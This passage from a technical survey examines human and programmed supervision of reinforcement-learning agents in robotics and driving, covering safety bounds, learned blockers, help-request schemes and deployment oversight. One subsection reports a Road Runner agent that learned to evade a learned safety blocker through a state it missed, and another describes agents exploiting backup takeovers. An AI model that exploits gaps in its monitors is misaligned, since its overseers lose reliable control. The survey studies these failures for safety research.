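This means every action in the data comes from the agent, so an on-policy algorithm such as PPO can learn from it without correction. The surrogate problem also has no separate safety constraint, so the program doesn't need to adjust a multiplier during training. Wagener and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1 per step, so the agent never gains by ending an episode early.

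Let $\hat\pi$ be the trained agent, and let $\varepsilon$ be the amount by which its return on the surrogate problem falls short of the best possible. With a penalty of 1 per takeover, the theorem for the agent alone is

$$\begin{aligned}
V^{*} - V^{\hat\pi} &\le \frac{2P^{*}}{1-\gamma} + \varepsilon,\\
\bar V^{\hat\pi} &\le \bar Q_0 + \frac{\delta+\sigma}{1-\gamma} + \varepsilon.
\end{aligned}$$

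The first line limits how far the agent's return can fall below the best policy's. $P^{*}$ is the discounted probability that the backup would override that best policy at some point in a run. With $\gamma = 0.99$, returns lie between 0 and 100. If $P^{*} = 0.05$, the agent's return can be up to $10 + \varepsilon$ lower than the best policy's.

On the surrogate problem, a takeover gives the best policy a penalty of 1 and removes at most 100 points of later reward, so with $P^{*} = 0.05$ the policy loses at most 5.05 points on average. The trained agent comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best surrogate return, and its return on the real task is at least as high as on the surrogate problem. Its return on the real task is therefore at most $5.05 + \varepsilon$ below the best policy's. The theorem has 10 instead of 5.05 because Wagener and colleagues round 101 up to 200 to simplify the formula.

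The proof of the second line compares runs with and without the backup. Until the first takeover they are identical. If the agent crashes when it acts alone, then either the supervised machine would also have crashed without a takeover, or the trigger would have fired at some point. Therefore

$$\text{risk alone} \le \text{risk of the executed policy} + \text{probability of a takeover}.$$

A well-trained agent rarely triggers a takeover. If it replaced each rejected action with one that the trigger accepts, it would avoid the penalty and lose no reward. An agent within $\varepsilon$ of the best return therefore triggers takeovers with a discounted probability of at most $\varepsilon$.

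The formula adds $\varepsilon$, an amount of return on a scale of 100, to a probability, so an agent only half a point short of the best return may have a crash probability 0.5 higher. The table shows how much each term adds when all of them look small.

| Term | Assumed size | Added to the risk bound |
|---|---|---|
| Backup's estimated risk from the start | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Threshold $\delta$ | 0.001 | 0.1 |
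| Error in every risk estimate | 0.001 | 0.199 |
| Return lost through imperfect training | 0.1 points out of 100 | 0.1 |

The bound is 0.309 with the backup available and 0.409 for the agent alone. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 would divide the last term by ten and, with $P^{*} = 0.05$, increase the possible loss of return only from 5.05 to 5.5 points. But large penalties make returns more variable and training less stable, so $\varepsilon$ may grow. Developers also can't measure $\varepsilon$ directly, because they don't know the best return on the surrogate problem.

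### When the agent has no acceptable action

The safety proof for the agent alone assumes that, wherever the backup can override the agent, the agent has an action that the trigger would accept. If the backup uses only commands that are also available to the agent, the assumption holds, because the agent could choose the least risky of them.

An emergency brake that only the human controls can violate the condition. Suppose the agent can brake at up to 3 m/s² and the human at up to 6 m/s². At 15 m/s, the agent needs 37.5 metres to stop before a wall and the human needs 18.75. The trigger stops the agent only if its next action would leave the human unable to stop in time, so the car can drive on until it is about 19 metres from the wall. By then, every action available to the agent leaves too little room even for the emergency brake. The human has to take over whatever the agent proposes,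 because the agent failed to brake 37.5 metres from the wall.

Wagener and colleagues use a two-route example to show how this can mislead the agent. One route earns a reward of 1 and leads to a state where the backup overrides every action. The other is safe but earns nothing. With a penalty of 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the first route is worth $1 - 0.99 = 0.01$, so the agent takes it. The backup prevents a crash every time during training, but without it the agent always crashes.

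A penalty of 10 would make the agent choose the safe route here, but no fixed penalty works for every task. If the takeover comes 230 steps after the agent earns the point, discounting reduces a penalty of 10 to 0.99, and the dangerous route is better for the agent again. It is more reliable to let the agent use the full brake, or to calculate the trigger as if the human had only the agent's weaker brake. The second option moves the takeover to about 37.5 metres, where the agent could still have avoided the takeover by braking fully.

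### How SAILR performed in simulation

All the backups in the experiments were programs. In the first task, a simulated robot earned reward for moving fast around a circle of radius 5, but it had to stay within 2.5 units of a vertical line through the centre. An agent that followed the circle would break this rule on every lap. The backup slowed the robot to a stop.

Wagener and colleagues estimated the risk in three ways: with neural networks trained on 10 million state-action pairs, with a simulation that used the robot's true mass, and with one that used half that mass. They used a penalty of 2 and repeated each experiment ten times. All three versions earned higher returns than the constrained methods, were safer when the agent acted alone, and had fewer violations during training.

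The second task used the HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner rewarded for speed, which had to keep one part of its body at a height between 0.4 and 1. One version of the trigger predicted the height one step ahead and fired if the prediction fell outside the range from 0.4 to 0.9. Another planned 16 steps ahead, using either the correct mass of 14 or an incorrect mass of 12. Over eight runs each, all versions had orders of magnitude fewer violations in training than the constrained methods. Their returns without a backup were comparable to those of constrained policy optimisation, a method meant to enforce a cost limit at every update.

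The agent trained with the one-step trigger had no violations in training but was consistently unsafe when it acted alone. Wagener and colleagues suspect that the trigger often fired too late for any action to keep the height within the range, as with the car 19 metres from the wall. Training had no violations because each episode ended at the takeover, but on a real robot someone would have to catch the machine. The agent trained with the planner was consistently safe when it acted alone.

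Tests with different penalties support this explanation. With the planner, any penalty above zero was enough to teach the agent to be safe, but with the one-step trigger, the penalty had to be relatively large. Larger penalties generally made the agent safer when it acted alone and lowered its return, as the theory predicts.

The theorem explains less of these results than it may seem to. Wagener and colleagues set the threshold to 0.08 with the neural networks and 0.2 with the planner, which adds 8 and 20 to the bound at their discount factor of 0.99. Because the bound limits a probability, any value above 1 is uninformative. A sharper version, which counts only the steps before a crash, still gives limits of 0.89 and 0.95 when the backup is perfectly safe and the estimates are exact. Only the first robot's simulated risk estimates used a threshold of zero, and in that case the bound depends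 on the simulation's accuracy.

Wagener and colleagues also made the estimates pessimistic by raising the cost gradually as the robot approached the boundary. When they counted only actual violations, the version with the correct mass was the only one that stayed safe in training and earned a high return. With half the true mass, violations kept accumulating and training became unstable.

The first task took 500 rounds of training with 4,000 steps each. At a tenth of a second per step, a human in the backup's place would have had to watch for more than 55 hours.

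### Two bounds on the risk during training

Expert-guided policy optimisation and Human-AI Copilot Optimization also have theorems that cover the policy executed during training, but not the agent acting alone. The theorems bound the expected discounted number of steps that lead to an unsafe state. This number can exceed 1, and its maximum is 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$.

In expert-guided policy optimisation, $\eta$ is the supervisor's density threshold for accepting an action. Let $p$ be the highest probability, in any state, that the supervisor's own action is unsafe. Let $K$ be the largest volume of actions that the supervisor accepts in any state; with a single steering command, it is the length of the accepted range. Peng and colleagues derive the bound

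$$C_{\text{exec}} \le \frac{p}{1-\gamma}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\eta} + \frac{\gamma K}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

The 1 in the brackets stands for the supervisor's own mistakes. The term $1/\eta$ covers unsafe actions that the supervisor accepts. The supervisor would choose each accepted action with a density of at least $\eta$ and rarely acts unsafely, so the unsafe part of the accepted range can't be larger than $p/\eta$. The last term covers accepted actions that lead to states in which the supervisor may fail later.

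With $p = 0.001$, $\gamma = 0.99$, $\eta = 0.05$ and $K = 0.5$, the brackets contain $1 + 20 + 49.5 = 70.5$, and the bound is about 7 discounted failures. With $p = 0.00001$, it is about 0.07. The higher error rate is closer to the rate in the experiments. The programmed supervisor had 1.26 collisions per test trip of at most 1,500 steps, so its average error rate was at least 0.00084 per step, and the highest rate in any state can't be lower than the average.

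Training was far safer than the bound guaranteed. In the small trial with a human supervisor, the safety cost averaged about 0.0004 per step, which corresponds to 0.04 discounted failures if the rate is steady.

The proof also has a gap in continuous control, because it replaces the probability that the agent chooses an unsafe action with the volume of unsafe actions. This is valid only if the agent's probability density never exceeds 1. On a steering scale from −1 to 1, a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 breaks this condition, with a peak density of about 4. In the example with $p = 0.001$, the unsafe part of the accepted range may be 0.02 long. An agent that always steers within that part fails every time, although the proof limits its chance of failure to 0.02.

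Limiting the agent's density to at most $M$ fixes the argument. The second term in the brackets then becomes $M/\eta$, and $K$ in the last term becomes 1. With $M = 4$, the bound rises from 7 to 18 at the higher error rate and from 0.07 to 0.18 at the lower one. The corrected bound still doesn't apply to a deterministic agent, which has no finite density.

For Human-AI Copilot Optimization, Li and colleagues replace the density test with the human's own judgement. They add a second error rate, $\kappa$, for unsafe actions that the human fails to stop. Their proof leads to

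$$C_{\text{exec}} \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(p + \kappa + \frac{\gamma\,p\,K}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

In the published theorem, the last term contains $p^2$ instead of $p$, which doesn't follow from the line before it. With $p = \kappa = 0.001$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $K = 0.5$, the published formula gives 0.2 discounted failures and the corrected one gives 5.15. Li and colleagues describe $\kappa$ as a probability, but the proof uses it as a limit on the volume of missed unsafe actions, so it needs the same assumption about the agent's density.

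The human driver averaged 0.16 collisions per trip, and each trip lasted at most 1,000 steps, so $p$ is at least 0.00016. Even if the driver had never missed an unsafe action, the corrected bound would be 0.8 discounted failures. The rate measured during training, about one violation per 1,000 steps, corresponds to 0.1 discounted failures.

### Testing the assumptions against a human

Both training-risk bounds depend on the supervisor's highest error rate in any state, so good average performance is not enough. A driver may make almost no mistakes on an open road but overlook a child behind a parked van. In that state, every action that keeps the car moving may be unsafe, and the driver would accept them all. *HAIM-DRL*, which makes the same two assumptions, required that its human expert fail no more than once in the experiment, which is weak evidence for a very low error rate. To show with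 95 per cent confidence that a supervisor's average error rate is below 0.00001, testers would need about 300,000 steps without a failure. That is more than eight hours of driving at ten decisions a second, and they would still know little about the error rate in rare states.

The proofs also assume that the supervisor judges each action before the machine executes it. If a human needs 1.5 seconds to react, an agent that acts ten times per second executes 15 actions in the meantime. If each raises the risk by 0.01, a single late takeover adds about 0.15, more than SAILR's threshold of 0.001 permits over a whole run. Li and colleagues account for late takeovers in the agent's penalty but not in their theorem. The theorem would apply again if a designer counted a state as unsafe as soon as a delayed takeover might fail, but the human would enter such states more often, which would raise the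 error rates in the formula.

SAILR also assumes that the backup keeps behaving the same way, because $\bar Q$ predicts the outcome if the backup drives from the next step on. A tired supervisor drives worse than the estimate reflects. If tiredness raises the risk by up to 0.002 in each state, $\sigma$ can reach about 0.004, and the bound grows by 0.4. A supervisor who relaxes as the agent improves causes the same problem.

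Finally, the risk function must be known. The neural networks in SAILR's first task learned from 10 million examples, and for each one a program simulated what would happen if the backup took over. A human could not practically provide that many examples. A driver who takes over when the situation feels dangerous applies some threshold, but the formula can't be evaluated without values for $\delta$ and $\sigma$.

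One step of SAILR's proof does not depend on any of these assumptions. If the supervisor doesn't intervene during a trip, the trip would have gone the same way without a supervisor, whatever the supervisor's skill, delay or mood. The probability that the agent would crash when driving alone is therefore at most the probability that a supervised trip includes a takeover or a crash. Testers can measure the latter probability without discounting. Pronovost and colleagues already record whether their programmed supervisor intervenes during a test run. If 3,000 independent trips pass without a takeover or a crash, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the agent alone would crash on fewer than about one in 1,000 similar trips.

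The agent has to stay the same throughout such a test and afterwards. Pronovost and colleagues' agent chooses actions randomly during training but always takes its most likely action in tests, so counting takeovers during training would measure a different policy from the one tested. A cautious supervisor also makes the result less informative. If the human takes over on one trip in ten, the test can't establish a crash rate below 10 per cent, even if the agent would never have crashed.

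## Reducing the hours of human supervision

Supervising 3,000 five-minute trips with no takeovers would take 250 hours, nearly all of them spent watching a car that needs no help. The supervisor must watch just as closely during training, because any step could be dangerous. Researchers have tried to reduce these hours by training a program to copy the supervisor, or by having a program call the human only when necessary.

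### A program that copies the supervisor

In 2017, Saunders and colleagues trained an image classifier, called the blocker, to take over from a human supervisor in three Atari games. Unlike in continuous control, the agent picks from a short list of joystick moves, so a supervisor can judge each move separately. A human watched every frame for 4.5 hours, with the game slowed down, and blocked any move that would cause a catastrophe. All the catastrophes were of a kind that a last-moment correction can avert. The team then paused the game and trained the blocker on the human's decisions. The blocker replaced the human while the game ran at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

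| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Catastrophes with supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle comes close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | 0.0001 per frame, against 0.005 without supervision |

Without supervision, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

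The blocker scores each move by how likely the human would be to block it and stops every move that scores above a threshold. Because a missed catastrophe matters far more than a needless block, the threshold can start very low, so that the blocker stops many harmless moves, and rise until the agent has enough freedom to learn the game. After blocking a move, the program either substitutes one that the human specified in advance or makes the agent choose again. Neither option carries over easily to continuous control. A fixed substitute such as full braking can be dangerous on a motorway, and an agent that has to choose again may well propose almost the same steering angle.

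One set of labels can serve several agents. The Pong blocker also stopped every catastrophe when Saunders and colleagues applied it to agents with different designs, including one they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden strip.

The blocker has to stay in place because even the agent that had mastered Pong attempted about 12 catastrophes per 1,000 episodes. The attempts stopped only when the researchers froze its network and made it always choose its most likely move. They attribute the problem to catastrophic forgetting, in which further training overwrites what a network learned earlier. In an ordinary agent that had mastered Pong, the probability of a catastrophic move kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten.

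### How an agent got past the blocker

In Road Runner, the agent's character flees from a coyote. Agents often learn to die deliberately at a particular moment, because the game then repeats part of the first level, where scoring is easier than on the second. An early version of the blocker prevented this, and deaths were rare for most of the training. After 16 million frames, however, the agent discovered that it could run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The blocker did not recognise the danger, presumably because that position looks different from the rest of the game. The death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent.

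Random exploration produced many ways of dying, and the reward reinforced the one that the blocker missed, so the agent did not need to know that a blocker existed. In the same way, a car in training could learn any steering command that its automatic supervisor wrongly accepts.

Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the blocker. With the retrained blocker, the average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, which would still mean 1,600 deaths over 16 million frames.

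### An estimate of the human time

Saunders and colleagues estimate the time $C$ that a human must spend watching as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}.$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time the human takes to judge one observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples the classifier needs, and $\rho$ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one. The first two rows of the table use their figures for Pong. The last two are made-up examples of a car that makes ten decisions a second, which the human has to judge in real time.

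| Case | $t_{\text{human}}$ | $\rho$ | $N_{\text{cat}}$ | Time spent watching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong with an untrained agent | 0.8 s | 166 | 120 | 4.4 hours |
| Pong with an agent that already avoids the strip | 0.8 s | 100,000 | 120 | 110 days |
| Car with one dangerous action an hour | 0.1 s | 36,000 | 120 | 120 hours |
| Car with one dangerous action in 1,000 hours | 0.1 s | 36 million | 120 | 14 years |

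These totals assume that somebody watches day and night. The figure of 120 examples is also very optimistic for a car, because the danger in Pong is confined to a single strip of the screen.

Training the blocker takes more human time when the agent is safer, because the agent attempts fewer catastrophes and the human has to watch for longer to collect the same number of examples. Supervision also takes longer when dangers appear late in a task. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it can fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimate that overseeing it would take at least a year. At Pong's 0.8 seconds per frame, it would take two and a half years without a break.

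### Why rare dangers are the hardest to learn

If one action in 100,000 is dangerous, a classifier can be 99.999 per cent accurate by labelling every action safe. A classifier that catches 99 per cent of dangerous actions and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of safe ones is far more useful, but still raises about 1,000 false alarms for every danger it catches. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, observe that existing predictors tend either to be too cautious or to overlook such events. They propose training in stages, on data in which dangerous events become gradually less rare. *"Curse of Rarity" for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) identifies this rarity, combined with the huge variety of driving situations, as the root cause of the safety problem in developing self-driving cars.

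A good human supervisor worsens the shortage of examples close to an accident. Suppose a driver always takes control from the agent when the car is 40 metres from a wall and travelling at 15 m/s, although it could still stop from 18.75 metres. The data then contain no decisions about whether to intervene when the agent is in control between those distances. A classifier trained on them will probably copy the driver's 40-metre limit, which works as long as the agent approaches the wall in the usual way. If the car swerves out from behind a lorry and the wall is suddenly 25 metres away, the classifier has to extrapolate. A careless driver would supply the missing examples by sometimes intervening later, but would also allow some collisions.

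The agent also loses experience. The survey *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) notes that if the intervention trigger is overly conservative, the agent may learn little about the limits of its competence.

The agent's behaviour keeps shifting as it learns, so a classifier trained on its early mistakes later has to judge a more skilled agent whose remaining mistakes look different. Saunders and colleagues suggest having the human label more data whenever the behaviour starts to shift, though this reduces the hours saved.

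Human supervisors may take over for reasons other than danger. In a study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, people tended to take over when the robot's progress stalled, so a program trained on their decisions would learn to recognise a stuck robot. Such a program can still save time in research. The researchers built a simulated supervisor whose probability of taking over depends on whether recent progress is below a threshold. Six learning methods ranked in the same order with this supervisor as with real ones, which suggests that developers can do much of their testing without people. The ranking is not evidence about how people respond to rare dangers.

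Because dangerous examples are rare, the finished classifier is also hard to test. If it catches all of 120 new dangerous examples, as many as the Pong blocker needed for training, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that it misses fewer than about one danger in 40. To show with the same confidence that it misses fewer than one in 1,000, they would need it to catch all of about 3,000 examples, drawn from the same kinds of danger that the machine will meet in use.

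### Supplying the missing examples

*Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) presents a hybrid method intended to get more from a short period of human supervision. The actions were again discrete, with agents moving one square at a time through small grid worlds containing fire or water. A human blocked dangerous moves for up to 1,000 steps before a classifier took over. The agent first learns a model of how the world responds and uses it to plan. It then continues with ordinary model-free learning, starting from the successful plans.

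| Catastrophes during training | Fire world | Water world |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free agent, no classifier | 162 | 188 |
| Model-free agent with classifier | 54 | 157 |
| Hybrid agent, no classifier | 49 | 100 |
| Hybrid agent with classifier | 7 | 22 |

The classifier helped both agents, but learning a model prevented many catastrophes even without the classifier. When trained on 1,000 labelled steps, the classifier caught every dangerous move in a separate test set if the steps came from the planning agent, and 96 per cent if they came from the model-free agent. With 750 steps, it caught 92 per cent using the planning agent's data and 100 per cent using the model-free agent's. The planning agent's data had a clearer advantage in false alarms, which were less common at every data size tested. A classifier that misses nothing in a test can still fail in use, and none of the combinations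 eliminated catastrophes in these very simple worlds.

People can also demonstrate failures on purpose. In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) used demonstrations of failures and of escapes from near-failures to train a predictive model and a recovery policy for a robot arm. The model predicts a few steps ahead whether the agent's actions will lead to a failure, and the recovery policy acts when the predicted risk is too high. The three real-world tasks included pushing fragile objects without hitting a wall. During training on these tasks, failures that required a human to intervene fell by 73.1 per cent on average, while task performance rose by 11.3 per cent.

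This moves part of the human's work to before training, when the person can create dangerous situations instead of waiting for them. It works for a fragile object on a bench, but nobody can stage collisions with pedestrians, and the demonstrations cover only the failures somebody thought of. Li, Lei and colleagues also keep the recovery policy fixed while the agent learns, because they have too few examples of failure to keep updating it. The policy therefore can't adapt if the agent finds a new way to fail.

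### An agent that calls when it is stuck

A program can decide when the human needs to be present, rather than copying the human. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the person could take breaks while the agent is far from danger or in familiar territory. They require that, for every new kind of catastrophe, the program either block the action itself or ensure that a human is supervising. Machine-gated triggers, such as ThriftyDAgger's tests for novelty and risk, are designed to call a human before trouble develops, but they do not guarantee it.

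*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar et al., 2022) studies an easier problem, in which the agent calls for help only after it is stuck. The paper defines a state as irreversible if the agent cannot return from it to its normal working states. For example, the agent may have knocked a peg off the table, which a human can put back. The paper's method, PAINT, trains a classifier to estimate the probability that the current state is reversible and requests a reset when the estimate falls below 0.5.

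The human also has to label past states, but only a few of them. Once the agent is stuck, it remains stuck until someone helps, so every recorded run has a reversible part followed by an irreversible part. The program selects the state in the middle of the run for the human to label. If that state is reversible, the agent got stuck later; otherwise, it was already stuck. Each label halves the number of states left to search, so a run of 100,000 states requires about 17 labels.

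To teach the agent to avoid getting stuck, the program treats every later step in an irreversible state as earning slightly less than the lowest possible reward. If $R_{\min}$ is that lowest reward and $\epsilon$ the extra penalty, an action that leads to an irreversible state has the value

$$Q = \frac{R_{\min} - \epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $R_{\min} = 0$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this is −10, lower than the value of any action that keeps the agent out of such states.

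Xie and colleagues tested PAINT on simulated continuous-control tasks. Moving a mug and inserting a peg took 80 and 124 resets respectively in 3 million steps, up to 15 times fewer than with earlier methods. The human also answered about 1,000 and 2,100 questions about reversibility. At ten decisions a second, training would last 83 hours, with a reset roughly every 40 minutes to an hour. A simulated runner that could flip onto its back needed about 750 resets and 8,700 answers.

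PAINT saves these hours only when a person can undo the agent's mistakes. A call for help after a car has hit someone is too late, so PAINT can reduce the work of resetting a robot but can't replace a safety driver. The agent may also fail to call for help. If it first reaches irreversible states late in training, the classifier may label them reversible, and the agent can remain stuck for a long time. Xie and colleagues left tests on real robots to future work.

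### Giving routine takeovers to programs

UniIntervene++ (October 2026) also reduces the need for human corrections. At each decision point, its scheduler selects what controls a real robot arm for the next stretch: the agent, a correction program that steers the arm towards a point on a successful demonstration, or a task program that carries out a plan built from simple movements and gripper commands. A human remains as a backstop but is not one of the scheduler's options.

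The scheduler is itself a reinforcement learner. If it chooses controller $\omega$ for $k$ steps, it receives

$$R = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \gamma^j r_{t+j} - c_\omega - c_{\text{dur}} \min\left(\frac{k}{K},\,1\right).$$

The first term is the task reward. The cost $c_\omega$ is zero for the agent and positive for either helper. The last term discourages long stretches under one controller, with $K$ as a reference length. Once the agent performs about as well as a helper, the helper's cost makes the agent the better choice.

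The agent regularly acts without help for a period, which it passes if it advances far enough along the demonstrated path without straying too far from it. These periods get longer after several passes in a row and shorter after the agent strays or has a safety failure. The agent also learns from the helpers' movements, which the system stores alongside the demonstrations.

Lin and colleagues compared four methods on five tasks, such as inserting a USB plug and folding a towel. AutoSERL derives its automatic help from one demonstration. UniIntervene, the predecessor of UniIntervene++, learns before training when and how to help, and then keeps those rules fixed.

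| Method | Success after training | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 84% | 54.03% |
| AutoSERL | 74% | 14.29% |
| UniIntervene | 84% | 18.84% |
| UniIntervene++ | 90% | 0.77% |

The agent still received help in 56 per cent of UniIntervene++'s steps, but nearly all of it came from programs. In one example, the gripper closed without catching a ring. AutoSERL moved the arm back to the demonstrated path with the gripper empty, while UniIntervene++ reopened the gripper and tried again. This ability to recover depends heavily on the task program. When Lin and colleagues removed the program, success fell to zero on both tasks they checked. Part of the saving in supervision therefore comes from work that engineers do in advance.

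Most of the human takeovers that automated systems replace may have little to do with safety. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) identifies attempts that are safe but make no progress as the main demand on human effort. A low takeover rate is therefore weak evidence about rare dangers. With UniIntervene++, the remaining human takeovers occurred mainly early in training, when the agent could enter unsafe states. The longest training run lasted 131 minutes, and a person controlled the arm for about 24 seconds of it. But the person had to be there to take over when needed, so the system reduces watching time much less than steering time.

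### When asking for help can be enough

Plaut and colleagues asked in 2024 whether an agent can avoid catastrophe while needing its supervisor less and less. In their model, the agent sees a state $x_t$ at each of $T$ steps and either chooses an action $y_t$ or queries a human mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent then takes the mentor's action. The mentor follows a fixed policy $\pi^m$, which need not be perfect. If $\mu_t(x,y)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$, the agent's regret is

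$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t).$$

The products are the probabilities that the mentor and the agent each get through all $T$ steps safely. A regret of 1 means that the mentor certainly avoids catastrophe and the agent certainly causes one.

They prove that if the share of steps with a query tends to zero, worst-case expected regret tends to 1 as $T$ grows. So in general, an agent must either keep querying or face almost certain catastrophe in some environments.

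The proof uses an environment in which answers hardly carry over from one state to another. As an example, let the state be a random number between 0 and 1, and divide this range into 20,000 sections. There are two actions, and a coin toss decides which one is right in each section. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and has a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe at its centre, or 1 in 80,000 on average. In a million steps with 1,000 queries, the agent learns the right action in at most 1,000 sections and has to guess in the others. About 475,000 of its actions will be wrong, so it avoids catastrophe with a probability of

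$$e^{-475{,}000/80{,}000} \approx 0.003.$$

A mentor who knows the right actions never causes a catastrophe. Each mistake is tiny, but there are too many of them.

Real supervisors' decisions are more regular than coin tosses, and the positive theorem relies on this by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of states to which the policies in the class can assign two actions in every possible combination. For rules of the form "brake if the wall is closer than $c$ metres", the VC dimension is 1, because no such rule brakes at the farther of two distances but not at the nearer. A class with a finite VC dimension is learnable here if the states are sufficiently random. If an adversary can choose the states, the class needs a finite Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes the adversary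 can force on the best possible learner.

Under these conditions, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and query rate both tend to zero. To keep mistakes infrequent, it gives each candidate policy a weight, lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers, and picks a policy at random according to the weights. It also asks the mentor at random from time to time to keep the weights accurate. To limit how dangerous each mistake can be, it checks whether the mentor has recommended the chosen policy's action in a nearby state, and asks before acting if not.

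In their 2025 sequel, Plaut and colleagues extend the result to agents that must also earn reward, whose actions affect later states, and that are never reset. They measure regret by comparing separate runs by the agent and the mentor from the same start, so an early mistake that ruins the agent's prospects adds to its regret at every later step. If an algorithm's total added risk of catastrophe is at most $R$ in every environment the theory covers, its reward falls at most $(T+1)R$ short of the mentor's. The agent's average loss per step and its query rate can therefore both tend to zero.

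### What the theorems require of a continuous machine

The decline in queries can be extremely slow. With $n$ variables in the state, the sequel's bound on the number of queries grows as

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)},$$

so the bound on the query rate falls as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. The table shows how long it would take to fall to one query in ten steps if all the constants in the formula were 1.

| Variables in the state | Steps needed | Time at ten decisions a second |
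|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^4$ | 17 minutes |
| 2 | $10^6$ | 28 hours |
| 4 | $10^{10}$ | 32 years |
| 8 | $10^{18}$ | 3 billion years |

Plaut and colleagues describe the growth as "only barely sublinear" when $n$ is large. This growth reflects the number of queries needed to cover a space with many dimensions. An agent might do much better than this upper bound, and they expect that starting from existing data could improve it considerably.

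The 2024 theorem allows continuous states, and the sequel excludes them only for mathematical convenience, but both theorems require a finite set of actions. The check for familiar situations relies on finding an earlier answer with the same action, and two real-valued steering angles almost never match exactly. A designer could restrict the car to a list of settings, but the bound on queries grows with the length of the list.

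Both theorems also need an assumption called local generalisation, which says that the mentor's answer in one state must be nearly as safe in a similar state:

$$\left|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\right| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert.$$

The constant $L$ limits how quickly the danger can grow with distance. The car in the earlier example travels at 15 m/s and needs 18.75 metres to stop. It moves 1.5 metres per decision, so if leaving the safe set counts as a catastrophe, it can safely continue for one more step only when it is at least 20.25 metres from the wall. If the mentor waits until this last moment to brake, "continue" is safe at 20.25 metres and catastrophic just inside that distance, so no finite $L$ works. If the mentor brakes from 25 metres, copying "continue" from just beyond that point becomes catastrophic only when the car is 4.75 metres closer, so $L$ can be about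 0.21 per metre. It is therefore easier to learn safely from a cautious mentor than from one who brakes at the last moment.

The agent must also measure the distance between situations perfectly. It doesn't need to know the best way to describe a situation, but it has to recognise every unfamiliar one, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably from camera images. The theorems also assume that the agent sees the complete state, so they don't cover cases such as a child hidden behind a van. Plaut and colleagues state that their algorithm is not ready for practical use.

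Finally, the agent waits for the mentor's answer before acting. A car at 15 m/s covers 75 metres in the five seconds a human might take to look up and respond, so it would have to ask that far in advance or stop somewhere safe first.

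## Human supervisors after deployment

A deployed agent needs help less often than one in training, but its supervisor's job does not get easier. Early in training, mistakes are frequent and mostly obvious. By deployment, the agent has learned to avoid most of them, and the supervisor has to deal with whatever training didn't cover or solve. The supervisor may also sit in an office and see the machine only through its cameras, or oversee several machines. Someone who works 1,600 hours a year with a machine that needs one takeover per 1,000 hours will take over less than twice a year on average.

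### Watching all the time or waiting for a call

The simplest arrangement is one person constantly watching one machine. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, tested it with Sirius, a system in which an operator watches every run of a robot arm and takes over with a hand controller. While the arm runs one version of the policy, a program trains the next by imitation on the recorded data, including the takeovers. Human corrections get half the total weight in training. The last 15 actions before each takeover get no weight, because the operator took about two seconds to react and the policy was probably already making mistakes during that time.

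After three rounds, Sirius's policies outperformed the best earlier methods by 8 per cent in simulation and 27 per cent on real robot arms, and the operator's share of control had fallen. Each task had only one operator, so the results may reflect that person's skill and tolerance of risk. The operator also rescued every failing run, so the data contained only runs that ended in success. Liu and colleagues found that a reinforcement learning algorithm struggled to learn values from such data.

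A supervisor on standby does something else until a program alerts them. In *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv et al., 2025), the program compares the robot's run so far with human demonstrations of the task. If the run is further from the closest demonstration than successful runs normally are, the robot joins a queue for the next free operator. It can also move back to an earlier position while a person resets the scene. The human's share of control fell by 23.3 percentage points over three rounds, compared with 8.8 for Sirius.

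The drawback is that a failure the program misses may go unnoticed. When the robot had to hang a mug on a holder, the program missed 22 per cent of failed runs and raised a false alarm in 18 per cent of successful ones. When it had to pour marbles into a bowl, the figures were 2 and 9 per cent. Some warnings also came late, because the program reacts to deviations that have already happened. The delay matters little if a mug falls over on a table, but it could make a warning useless in a moving car.

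Takeovers can also update a policy that many robots share. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train such a policy on 16 two-armed robots doing eight tasks, including restocking shelves and making tea. The robots sent their attempts and the human takeovers to a central program, which returned a new policy every 50 training steps. An episode earned a reward of 1 if it ended in success, even after a takeover. After four hours and about 60 robot-hours of data, the average score reached 0.95. On the four longest tasks it was 0.91, compared with 0.73 for HG-DAgger. These scores are averages over the steps of a task, so a robot that always failed one step in eight would still score 0.88.

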